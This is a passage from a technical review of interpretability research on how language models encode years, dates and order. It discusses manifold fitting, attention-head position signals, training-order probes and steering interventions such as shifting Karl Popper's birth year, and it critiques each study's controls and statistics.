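Curves made from year tokens have a simpler confound, because "1850" is also a number and Karkada and colleagues expect number lines to form the same kind of open curve. A model could therefore place 1850 between 1840 and 1860 without associating it with any history. The kinks at the World Wars suggest that the Wikipedia vectors encode more than numerical order. One could test a language model by comparing the curves from phrases like "in the year 1850" and "1850 kilograms". If the year curve reflects history, the kinks should appear only with the year phrases.

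### Lines, semicircles and clusters

A plot can suggest a curve when a line would fit equally well. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, therefore make shapes compete. Each shape is a rule for how far apart two labels should be. With labels rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a gap of $\delta$ between two of them, three of the rules are

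$$d_{\text{line}} = \delta, \qquad d_{\text{semicircle}} = 2\sin\frac{\pi\delta}{2}, \qquad d_{\text{circle}} = 2\sin\big(\pi \min(\delta, 1-\delta)\big)$$

In a cluster, all different labels are equally far apart. The remaining rules are logarithmic versions of the line and semicircle, and a circle for discrete steps. For each rule, the method finds the linear projection $W$ of the model's vectors into three dimensions that best reproduces the distances. It then measures the mismatch on held-out items, called the stress:

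$$\text{stress} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert Wx_i - Wx_j\rVert - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

The score is minus the logarithm of the stress, so a higher score means a better fit. The stress stays high when the labels are shuffled, which shows that the method can't make arbitrary data fit whatever shape is chosen.

For birthdays within a year, the circle fit best in all five instruction-tuned models, with scores from 2.48 to 3.27. When the models were asked who was born in summer, the same dates formed clusters instead. So the best-fitting shape depends on the task as well as the dates.

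The historical test used events between 1900 and 2000. A typical prompt states that Emma was born on the day Pius X became Pope, describes two other people in the same way, and asks who is oldest. The year doesn't appear in the prompt, so a number line in the tokens can't directly explain the result.

| Model | Best shape | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | Semicircle | 2.64 | 18% |
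| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | Semicircle | 2.27 | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | Semicircle | 2.19 | 49% |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | Semicircle | 2.04 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | Semicircle | 1.96 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | Semicircle | 1.76 | 8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, base | Logarithmic line | 1.42 | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | Discrete circle | 1.10 | 1% |

The semicircle's lead is less secure than it looks in the table. Tiblias and colleagues note that scores for different shapes are often close. They resampled the data 500 times and tested the ranks to separate the shapes, but resampling adds no new data, and with enough repetitions even a very small difference can look significant.

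A semicircle is also the one curve that still allows a perfect straight timeline, because projecting it onto its diameter keeps every point in order and only squeezes the points near each end closer together. The co-occurrence theory predicts a curve that goes further round, so the same projection would put some points out of order. That curve is not among the seven candidates, but it would be easy to add because its distances are proportional to $\sqrt{1 - e^{-\delta/\sigma}}$. A random walk, with distances proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, would be a useful alternative to test.

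To test whether the models use these shapes, Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the part of the vector that the method had found. On the birthday task, noise in just two dimensions reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B, while equal noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. They repeated the experiment with seasons and times of day, but not with historical events. The results show that those two dimensions matter, but not that the circular arrangement within them does, because noise would damage the same information in any arrangement.

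They also found that better-fitting shapes correlated with higher accuracy across tasks in three Llama models (Spearman correlation 0.51). For historical events, however, the model with the best semicircle has the lowest accuracy of the three.

### The most readable function of the year

Another method lets the data choose the shape. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* fits a function of the date and the probe's weights together, looking for the function $f$ that a linear probe can read most accurately:

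$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b} \sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w \cdot x_i - b\big)^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the release date of a song, film or book, and $x_i$ is its vector in Llama-2-7B. The function must have mean zero and variance one, since otherwise a constant would be the most readable function. A penalty keeps the function smooth. The method then searches for the next most readable function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

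In every layer, the function of the date that the probe read best was very close to the year itself. A straight date direction is therefore a good first description of these works, although the probe could also read several curved functions of the date. This result also fits the co-occurrence theory, whose first wave is almost a straight line when the reach is long. The wave differs from a straight line mainly at the ends of the range, where it would flatten or turn back, so the works to check are those from the early 1950s and the late 2010s.

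## Orders assigned at random by the experimenter

Historical dates are fixed, so an experimenter can't move a film from 1952 to 2018 to see whether its score changes. Content and date therefore always change together, as they did in the daily news. Two groups avoided this problem by setting an order themselves and then looking for it inside a model. One used the order of passages in a long prompt, and the other used the order in which a model learned facts.

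A passage's position in a prompt is the amount of text before it, and training order is when the model encountered a fact. Neither is a historical date. For example, the model may have encountered Charlemagne and Carl Sagan in the same training batch. Recovering these orders therefore validates the testing method but is not evidence of a historical timeline.

Random assignment also repairs the permutation test, which fails on smooth series. If the experimenter shuffled the items in the first place, every reshuffle is an order that the experiment could equally well have used. With $m$ reshuffles, of which $b$ score at least as well as the real order, the p-value is

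$$p = \frac{1 + b}{m + 1}$$

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a test is exact when the training data are randomly shuffled, whatever the data contain.

### Position among random words

In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama 3.1 models a text of about 100,000 tokens, followed by two 50-word passages from it, and asked which passage came first. On Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, accuracy reached at least 70% for passages far apart. Accuracy hardly changed when the team shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, so the models weren't relying mainly on the plot.

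The team then searched the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a value vector for each token, and its output at a later token is a weighted average of these vectors. For every passage, the team averaged each head's value vectors from the first reading and separately averaged its outputs from when the passage reappeared in the question.

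They found a direction for each head using 60,000 random English nouns, cut into 1,200 segments of 50 words. The direction was the first principal component of the segment averages, and they used the true positions only to choose its sign. Random nouns have no topic or trend, and averaging 50 of them shrinks the variation from individual words by a factor of about seven, so if a head's vectors contain a steady signal of position, that signal is likely to be the largest variation left.

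Next, they applied each direction unchanged to five other documents: a House of Commons transcript from September 2025 and four shuffled versions of the novel. They had removed dates, chapter numbers and similar markers from the texts. They measured the order of the passages with Kendall's tau and combined the results into a score that is high only if the same direction orders the passages both on first reading and in the question. One head in each model scored far higher than the rest: head 11 in layer 8 of the 8-billion-parameter model, and head 21 in layer 14 of the 70-billion-parameter model.

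The paper plots tau for the Llama heads without giving the values. It gives the combined score for two other models, which the team tested on prompts of 8,000 tokens. The best head scored 0.53 in Mistral-7B and 0.40 in Qwen2.5-7B, which was 0.22 and 0.13 higher, respectively, than the second-best head in each model.

Ridge probes trained to predict each segment's position identified the same heads. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the team used a very large penalty of 100,000. If segments differ mainly by position, such a probe points in nearly the same direction as the first principal component. A probe with a small penalty could also read position from heads where position accounts for little of the variation, so the best head might stand out less.

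Random order rules out vocabulary, topic and plot as explanations, because the word "castle" is as likely to fall in the first segment as in the last, and each passage of the novel has a different position in each shuffled version.

Testing a direction on new documents also helps distinguish a real ordering from drift. If a head averages over all the preceding text, its vectors will drift slowly even when the words are random, and their first principal component may put one document in order. In another document, however, the vectors are as likely to drift backwards along that direction as forwards. With 1,024 heads to choose from, one could still do well on five documents by chance. If every head's vectors followed an independent random walk, the best average tau over five documents could be about 0.6.

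Luck is unlikely to explain the result for the chosen head in the smaller model. In a further check, the team refitted the head's direction on a new sequence of random tokens and tested it on nine others. The head still encoded the order, and the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.69 with the original, compared with about 0.09 typically for two unrelated directions in the head's 128 dimensions.

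That check was meant to rule out a simpler position signal. Llama models use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that determine attention by an angle set by position. The order became clearer when the team switched this encoding off, and a model with random weights showed little order with the encoding on or off. Training therefore seems to produce most of the signal.

A transformer can work out position without any positional encoding, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of $1/t$ at position $t$, and this weight is enough to determine how much text has gone by. Position is the right quantity for judging which passage came first, but reading in sequence doesn't produce a similar signal for historical dates. *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* takes up the same amount of text whether the model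 dates it to 1926 or 1826.

Pink and colleagues also found evidence that the models use the direction. Removing it from the chosen head's output during the question lowered accuracy by 10–15%, to near chance. In a separate test, the smaller model had to put four passages from *The Picture of Dorian Gray* in order. Disabling the head reduced tau from 0.31 to 0.11 with 25,000 words of context, but only from 0.63 to 0.54 with 500 words, so other parts of the model probably help over short distances.

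### The order of fine-tuning

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings such as "sjdhf" and wrote questions and answers about their lives. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes over each. Afterwards, they asked about each string in a form not used in fine-tuning, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded the model's activations before it answered.

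Averaging the activations within each group gives six points. The team defined the direction as the difference between the first and last groups' points, averaged over two training runs and several test questions. This direction put all six groups in training order in those runs and in two further runs with different strings. The chance of six groups falling in the right order at random is 1 in 720, so the chance of this happening in both new runs is about 1 in 518,000.

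This transfer is stronger evidence than the shape of the points. In one plot, the first principal component accounted for 72% of the variance of the six points, but it would account for 64% with six successive points on a high-dimensional random walk. However, the lines from the four training runs were parallel, which independent random walks would not be. The team suspects that the direction already existed in the model before fine-tuning.

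A linear probe distinguished individual people in the first group from those in the last with over 90% accuracy on people it had not been trained on. Groups closer together in training were harder to tell apart. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy was about 80%.

The strings were random, but the paper doesn't say whether the division into groups was. If one group had more kings or more recent births, a probe could in principle identify that group from facts the model had learned. This explanation is unlikely, because the probes did no better than chance when the team trained the model on all the groups mixed together from the start.

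The team then used a model trained in two stages to test whether the probe was detecting something simpler than order. They discarded some of the probe's training examples until the two stages matched on a set of statistics, and compared the resulting probe with one trained after discarding the same number of examples at random.

| Possible shortcut | Statistics matched | Effect beyond random removal |
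|---|---|---|
| Activation size and shape | Length, largest value and four moments | Lower accuracy at two or three of the last ten tokens |
| Confidence | Entropy, largest output score and five others | Lower accuracy at two of the last ten tokens |
| Loss on earlier tokens | Likelihoods and entropies of previous tokens | Almost none at most tokens |
| Uncertainty about what follows | Entropy and variety of 20 sampled continuations | A few percentage points at most tokens |

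At the last token, the average activation length was 15.43 for the early stage and 16.14 for the late one, a gap of 0.64 standard deviations. If the lengths are roughly normally distributed, guessing the stage from length alone would be right about 62% of the time. But at another token, where the average lengths were equal, the probe reached about 70% accuracy.

These checks make the simplest explanations unlikely, but they don't fully control for how well the model remembers each person. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* reports a quick experiment on the same Llama model, prompted by this study. In most of the later layers, a linear map from the activations could predict how highly the model had just scored the correct token, with an R-squared above 0.6. If the model predicts recently learned material better, a probe for training order could be detecting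 that difference in accuracy instead. Matching the likelihoods of earlier tokens addresses part of this objection, but none of the matched statistics measures whether the model can recall a person's birth date or occupation.

Models commonly remember later training examples better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues correlated the order of training examples with the likelihoods that models assign to them. In over 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models, later examples tended to have higher likelihoods, and the p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. The original developers had shuffled the data, so content can't explain the correlation.

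A group's position along the direction also depends on how much the model was trained on it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one group again at the end, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the direction. Giving a group 15 passes instead of 5 also moved it that way, and they expect that a group from a long early stage could end up closer to the "most recent" end than one from a short later stage. After 30 more passes over all the groups mixed together, the probe could still distinguish the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy, although the model had seen all of them equally recently. "Recency" therefore only approximately describes what the direction measures.

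The signal is also tied mainly to names rather than to individual facts. When both stages included every person but asked different types of question about them, probes correctly identified the stage containing a particular question only about 60% of the time.

Random assignment removes only differences that the groups would have had in any order, such as who was in them. It doesn't remove forgetting, because the order causes it. To separate order from memory, an experimenter could train the model on the earlier groups for longer, until it recalls every group equally well, and then check whether the direction still puts the groups in order.

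### Invented events with random dates

An experimenter can also put the same text at any position in a prompt. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) uses this to split a model's internal vectors into parts. The position part is the average vector at that position over many texts, minus the overall average, so the content of any single text mostly cancels out. An experimenter can't change the date of a real event, such as Charlemagne's death in 814, but can invent events and give them any date.

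Part of this design already exists in research on how models learn facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) used 100,000 invented people whose birth dates were random and independent of their other details. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) also assigned random birth dates and wrote them into several sentence templates. Testing a historical date direction would take a few more steps:

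1. Fit the direction on real historical figures and fix it.
2. Invent about 2,000 events and give each a random year between 1700 and 2000.
3. Fine-tune the model on short texts about the events, in shuffled order and with the same number of mentions for each.
4. Score the events along the fixed direction, using prompts that name an event without giving its date.

With 2,000 independently dated events, tau varies so little by chance that even a weak timeline would be detectable. The third step shuffles the events because a model trained on them in date order could sort them by how recently they appeared in training.

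Each event, such as a flood or a tannery fire, has to be plausible in any of the 300 years. A railway strike in 1720 would conflict with what the model has already learned. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) created this kind of conflict by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on false statements about well-known facts. The model then answered only 18% of questions about related facts correctly. Their benchmark avoids such conflicts by using fictional events from 2030 to 2035, which they checked for consistency with one another.

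An invented name could still sound old-fashioned, and with random years this would only add noise. A second copy of the model, trained on the same events with newly drawn years, removes even that. If $q_i$ is the part of event $i$'s score that comes from its name and description, and $t_i$ is its assigned year, then

$$s_i = \alpha + \beta t_i + q_i + \text{noise}$$

Subtracting the scores in copy A from those in copy B cancels $q_i$:

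$$s_i^B - s_i^A = (\alpha^B - \alpha^A) + \beta\,(t_i^B - t_i^A) + \text{noise}$$

The slope $\beta$ then measures how far the score follows the assigned year alone.

The model might still associate each name only with the number printed beside it. To test for this, the experimenter can include an unrelated number from the same range, such as 1,843 sacks of grain lost in the flood, and check that it has no effect on the score. A stricter test leaves out the years, gives intervals instead, for example that the flood came 40 years before the fire, and ties a few events to real ones.

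Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, did something similar with maps. He trained small models on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities without showing them any coordinates. For most of the tasks, a linear probe could recover the coordinates. He then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic by fine-tuning. The model could use the new cities in other tasks if the fine-tuning questions were about angles, but only for distances if they were about distances.

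Invented events could therefore fall out of their assigned order along the direction because fine-tuning didn't connect them to the rest of the model's knowledge, even if the model has a timeline for real history. To check for this, the experimenter could ask the model which of two invented events came first, wording the question in a way that the training texts never did. If the model can't answer, a low tau is only weak evidence against the direction.

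If the events' scores follow their assigned dates, $\beta$ can be compared with the slope for real people. Suppose scores rise by 1 unit per century for real people and by 0.3 for invented events. The direction would then respond to dates even without period vocabulary. The difference of 0.7 could come from vocabulary and other associations, or the model may have learned the invented dates less thoroughly than the real ones.

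## Changing the year inside the model

Even if invented events fell in their assigned order along a date direction, the model might not use that direction to answer questions. A probe finds the direction that best predicts the date, and the later layers may use a different one. Suppose two coordinates of a model's vector rise with the year at the same rate, with independent noise whose standard deviation is three times as large in the first as in the second. The best probe weights them 1 to 9, so its direction is (0.11, 0.99). If the later layers use only the first coordinate, pushing the vector one unit along the probe's direction moves that coordinate by just 0.11, so the direction is a poor way to change the answer even though the probe is accurate.

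Real models can encode information without using it. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied how models learn from examples in a prompt which sentence structure to prefer. They found a direction for verb bias, a verb's tendency to favour one structure over another, and editing vectors along it shifted the model's preferences. The same vectors encoded error signals that could have driven the learning, but the model didn't use those signals when producing text.

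An intervention tests for use by changing a vector $h$ partway through the computation and letting the later layers run as normal. With a direction $d$ of length one, there are three common ways to do this:

$$\text{push:}\quad h' = h + \alpha d$$

$$\text{remove:}\quad h' = h - \big((h - \mu) \cdot d\big)\, d$$

$$\text{swap:}\quad h' = h + \big((h_{\text{source}} - h) \cdot d\big)\, d$$

Pushing a vector along $d$ tests whether the direction can change the output. Removal sets the projection score to that of the average vector $\mu$ to test whether the model needs the differences in score between items. A swap replaces the score with one from another prompt and leaves everything at right angles to $d$ unchanged. Its advantage is that the model really produces the new score, whereas a large push can create a vector unlike any the later layers normally receive.

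### One neuron in Llama-2

In an early attempt in 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons in Llama-2 whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes. One of these, neuron 3610 in layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so the next digit would give the decade. They held the neuron at a fixed value on every token, repeated this for a range of values, and tracked the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. For all three works they tried (a song, a film and a book), changing this one neuron could change the predicted digit.

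For comparison, they did the same with neurons 0 to 8 in the same layer. Nine neurons are too few for strong evidence. If we treat them as random draws, the lowest possible p-value is 0.1, which requires the time neuron to rank first out of ten. The comparison neurons may also have had weaker effects for reasons unrelated to time, such as smaller output weights. A fairer comparison would use neurons matched on the size of their effect on the residual stream.

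A second experiment makes the neuron's role less clear. Gurnee and Tegmark set the neuron to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten tokens where the model's predictions worsened most. Only two were digits of a year, and the other eight were parts of titles or names, mostly of songs and albums. In the worst case, the probability of the correct token fell to about a third of its normal value.

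This could mean that the neuron mainly handles pop music and affects dates only as a side effect. But the release date also helps to predict a title, because a single from 1993 is more likely to come from a 1993 album. Ten extreme cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. One could test this by comparing the average loss on year digits with the average loss on titles whose sentences contain no date.

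### Moving Karl Popper's birth

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), Heinzerling and Inui shifted activations along whole directions instead of changing single neurons. They asked Llama 2 questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" for 1,000 well-known people. They then used partial least squares, a regression method, to find the directions in the activations that varied most closely with the year the model gave, whether or not it was correct. Fitting to the model's own answer suits a test of whether the model uses a direction, because the aim is to change that answer.

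For Llama 2 13B, seven such directions together predicted the birth years with an R-squared of 0.91. Regressions on shuffled answers or random vectors produced no comparable result.

They next pushed the vectors of 100 people who were not used in the regression along one direction at a time, at 80 strengths from strongly negative to strongly positive. Each push was applied to five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the name. The table gives the model's answers for Popper, whose real birth year is 1902, along the first and fifth directions. A strength of 1 is the largest push.

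| Strength of push | Answer along the first direction | Answer along the fifth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.7 | 1619 | 1880 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

The model's answers follow pushes along the fifth direction almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The first direction comes closest to predicting the model's answers, but pushes along it give a lower correlation (0.91) and a strange jump to 1619. The correlation for the sixth is only 0.39. If a researcher tries several directions and reports the best, the result needs a correction for that search too.

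The changes are uneven, which the rank correlation does not show. The strongest positive push along the fifth direction adds 110 years, but the strongest negative push subtracts only 22, and most of that decrease has happened by −0.2. Some years may be easier for the model to produce because they are common in the training data. Heinzerling and Inui suggest this explanation for similar jumps in their model's answers about population.

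The correlation between the strength of the push and the answer, averaged over the 100 people, was 0.84 for birth year. It was 0.90 for the year someone's career began, 0.88 for the elevation of places, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

The side effects were large. Pushing along a birth-year direction while asking for the person's death year gave a correlation of 0.68. That one is partly legitimate, since someone born later should also die later. But it doesn't explain the averages over all combinations of properties:

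| Model | Effect on the intended property | Effect on other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |

In the smaller model, a push intended for one property affected the others almost as consistently as the intended one. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the properties share a subspace for generic numerical ranges, which later layers turn into a year, a height or a population depending on the question. If so, the birth-year direction is partly a direction for larger numbers in general.

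One could test this by fitting a direction $g$, of length one, to properties that have nothing to do with time, such as population and elevation, and removing it from the birth-year direction $u$:

$$u' = u - (u \cdot g)\, g$$

If pushing along $u'$ still moves birth years but no longer moves populations, the model has something more specific to time.

If dates lie on a curve, a straight push also soon leaves the region where real years are found. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* therefore steered Llama-2-7B with vectors that trace the curve it had fitted to the release dates of songs, films and books. This could move the model's completions towards a chosen year, which is evidence that the fitted curve affects the output. Showing that the bend matters would still require a comparison with straight pushes of the same length.

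### Swapping years between prompts

The most carefully controlled of these experiments concerns the current year, not historical dates. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (August 2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues gave models prompts of the form "In 1960 there" and compared the total probability of "was" and "were" as the next word with that of "is", "are" and "will". A model's implied current year is the first year for which the past-tense total is lower. In 13 base models, this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. For OLMo2-7B, whose data end in December 2023, it was 2024.

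The team then looked for the part of OLMo2-7B's residual stream that determines the tense of the next verb. They took pairs of prompts with different years and swapped the score along one direction, as in the formula above. If that direction determines the tense, replacing the score for "In 1850 there" with the score for "In 2900 there" should change "was" to "is" or "will". They trained the direction on 20,480 pairs to make these swaps succeed, and tested it on 1,024 others. Accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model's tense fits the year whose score was swapped in.

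The swaps worked from layer 4 to layer 22, at the last token of the year. (The model splits "2002" into "200" and "2".)

To check the search itself, the team also ran it on a copy of the model with random weights, where it failed at every layer. A randomly chosen direction in the real model scored 14%, which is the share of test pairs in which both years take the same tense, so the tense doesn't have to change.

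### Numbers that look like years

The team also took source scores from prompts that contain no year and inserted them into prompts that do. Some source prompts were sums, such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is", and others were phrases, such as "In summary there". Another control kept real years but put both prompts in capitals. The table gives the accuracy at selected layers.

| Layer | Numbers in sums | Words instead of years | Years in capitalised prompts |
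|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 18 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 22 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 24 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

In the early layers, swaps work as well with 1789 in a sum as with 1789 in a date, so the direction there responds to numbers that look like years, whatever their role in the text. In later layers, swaps with numbers in sums work less well, which Van Adrichem and colleagues read as a sign that the direction becomes specific to dates. The evidence for this comes only from about layers 16 to 22, because after that swaps fail even with real years.

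The direction might respond only to a number's first digit, which is even simpler than its size. The years in the experiment run from 1000 to 4000. If they are spread evenly, the rule "past tense if the number begins with 1" is right for about 99% of them, since it fails only for 2000 to 2023. Eight of the nine numbers that end the sums also begin with 1, and the ninth is 2001. A direction that recorded only the first digit could therefore pass both tests. Restricting the swaps to years between 1990 and 2050 would make that rule useless for most pairs.

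The result for words also deserves more attention than the paper gives it. All the word prompts lead to the present tense, and the team inserted the scores from these prompts only into prompts that led to the past tense. A swap that does nothing would therefore score zero, but the paper compares the peak of 46% with the 50% expected from random guessing. At layers 16 and 18, taking the score from a phrase such as "In summary" changed the tense almost half the time. By that depth, the direction may partly represent the tense of the upcoming verb instead of the year.

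None of this shows that the direction orders years. The output has only two values, so swapping 1750 for 1850 should not change it, and a direction that only marks whether a year is in the past could also give perfect accuracy. Testing for order would require a question with more possible answers, such as which century a year belongs to.

The mechanism also seems to depend on numerals. When the team replaced the year with a named event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the OLMo2 models mostly predicted the past tense, even for events later than their training data. If a model encodes the fact that those games take place in 2026, it doesn't use this date as it uses the number 2026. A direction found this way is therefore weak evidence of how the model places people and events that have no year beside them.

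The year a model states as current and the year its verb tenses imply can be changed separately. A version of OLMo2-1B fine-tuned with the year in its system prompt stated the year it was given for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verb tenses shifted to match for only 1.7%. Edits to the weights moved the year at which the verb tense changes to within six years of each of eight targets, but the model still stated the year as 2022 or 2023. A claim that the model uses a direction is therefore incomplete unless it names the task.

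### Straighter years and better answers

Some researchers have looked for evidence of use by comparing models instead of changing them. In March 2026, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested models on 15,000 questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, in five languages. It also measured how well a linear probe could read the parts of a date from each model's vectors, and called this linearity. The correlation between linearity and accuracy across models varied widely by language:

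| Language | Correlation |
|---|---|
| English | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 0.75 |
| German | 0.44 |
| Arabic | 0.34 |
| Hausa | 0.10 |

In Arabic and Hausa, how badly the tokenizer broke up the dates was a better predictor of errors.

The differences between languages are less certain than they look. If each correlation was computed from the 19 models in the study's main regression, the 95% interval is about 0.49 to 0.91 for English and about −0.02 to 0.75 for German. The regression covers 285,000 answers, but linearity has only one value for each model and language, so there are at most 95 values in total.

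The main problem is that models differ in many ways at once, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. A model trained on more or better English text will probably have more orderly vectors for English dates and also answer more English questions correctly, even if it never uses that order to find its answers. The regression controls for some models being better overall, but not for a model being especially good in one language. The paper describes these analyses as correlational.

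An intervention avoids this problem because it compares a model with itself. One could add noise along the model's year direction, as others have done for birthdays within a year, and check whether date arithmetic gets worse while arithmetic on ordinary numbers does not. If both get worse, the model probably uses the same number line for dates and ordinary numbers. If neither gets worse, the correlation between models probably comes from their training.

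### Controls for a push

The basic comparison is with random directions. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of the direction that determines which language a model writes in, scales each random vector to the same length as the real push. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random directions, and a few hundred would be better.

Random directions are fairly easy to beat, though, because most of them correspond to nothing the model represents. Directions fitted to the same vectors with the years shuffled, or directions for other properties of the same people, would be harder to beat.

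Outputs that have nothing to do with time should stay the same. After a push on Popper's birth year, the model should still call him a philosopher. If it doesn't, the push may have replaced him with somebody else who has a later birth year. Numerical answers, such as the population of his home town, are the most useful check because of the side effects that Heinzerling and Inui found. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of verb tense and aspect, checks whether steering tense also changes aspect, and vice versa. It also counts outputs that lack a verb or repeat themselves excessively, since a strong enough push can break the model.

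A larger push should also move the answer further, in the right order and by roughly the right amount. If $w$ holds the probe's weights in years per unit, a push of strength $\alpha$ changes the probe's reading by $\alpha\,(w \cdot d)$ years. We can compare this with the change in the model's answer:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{change in the model's answer}}{\alpha\,(w \cdot d)}$$

For the five historical figures in the first section, the probe's weights were 23.6 and 30.0, so a push of two units along its direction should add about 76 years. If the model's answer for Newton's death then moves from 1727 to about 1803, the gain is 1. A gain near zero would mean that the probe reads something the model hardly uses. Averaging all the years the model might give, weighted by their probabilities, helps because its most likely answer tends to jump between popular years.

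The location of the push also matters. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes changing the input vectors from changing the final token's vector, which directly affects the output. A push at the final token might only favour the digits of later years. Pushing at the person's name, many layers before the answer, reduces this risk.

A test should repeat the same push in different prompts, because its effect may differ between them. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) steered a model along a direction that made it more likely to answer yes in simple contexts. For one set of questions, steering in the middle of a long conversation had the opposite effect to steering in an empty prompt.

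A question without a numerical answer would be a particularly good test. Popper was born ten years before Alan Turing. Suppose we push Popper's vector along the direction until the model gives his birth year as 1929, and then ask which man was born first. If the model now names Turing, the direction affects more than the digits the model writes. If it still names Popper, the push has changed the year the model gives without changing where it places him in time.
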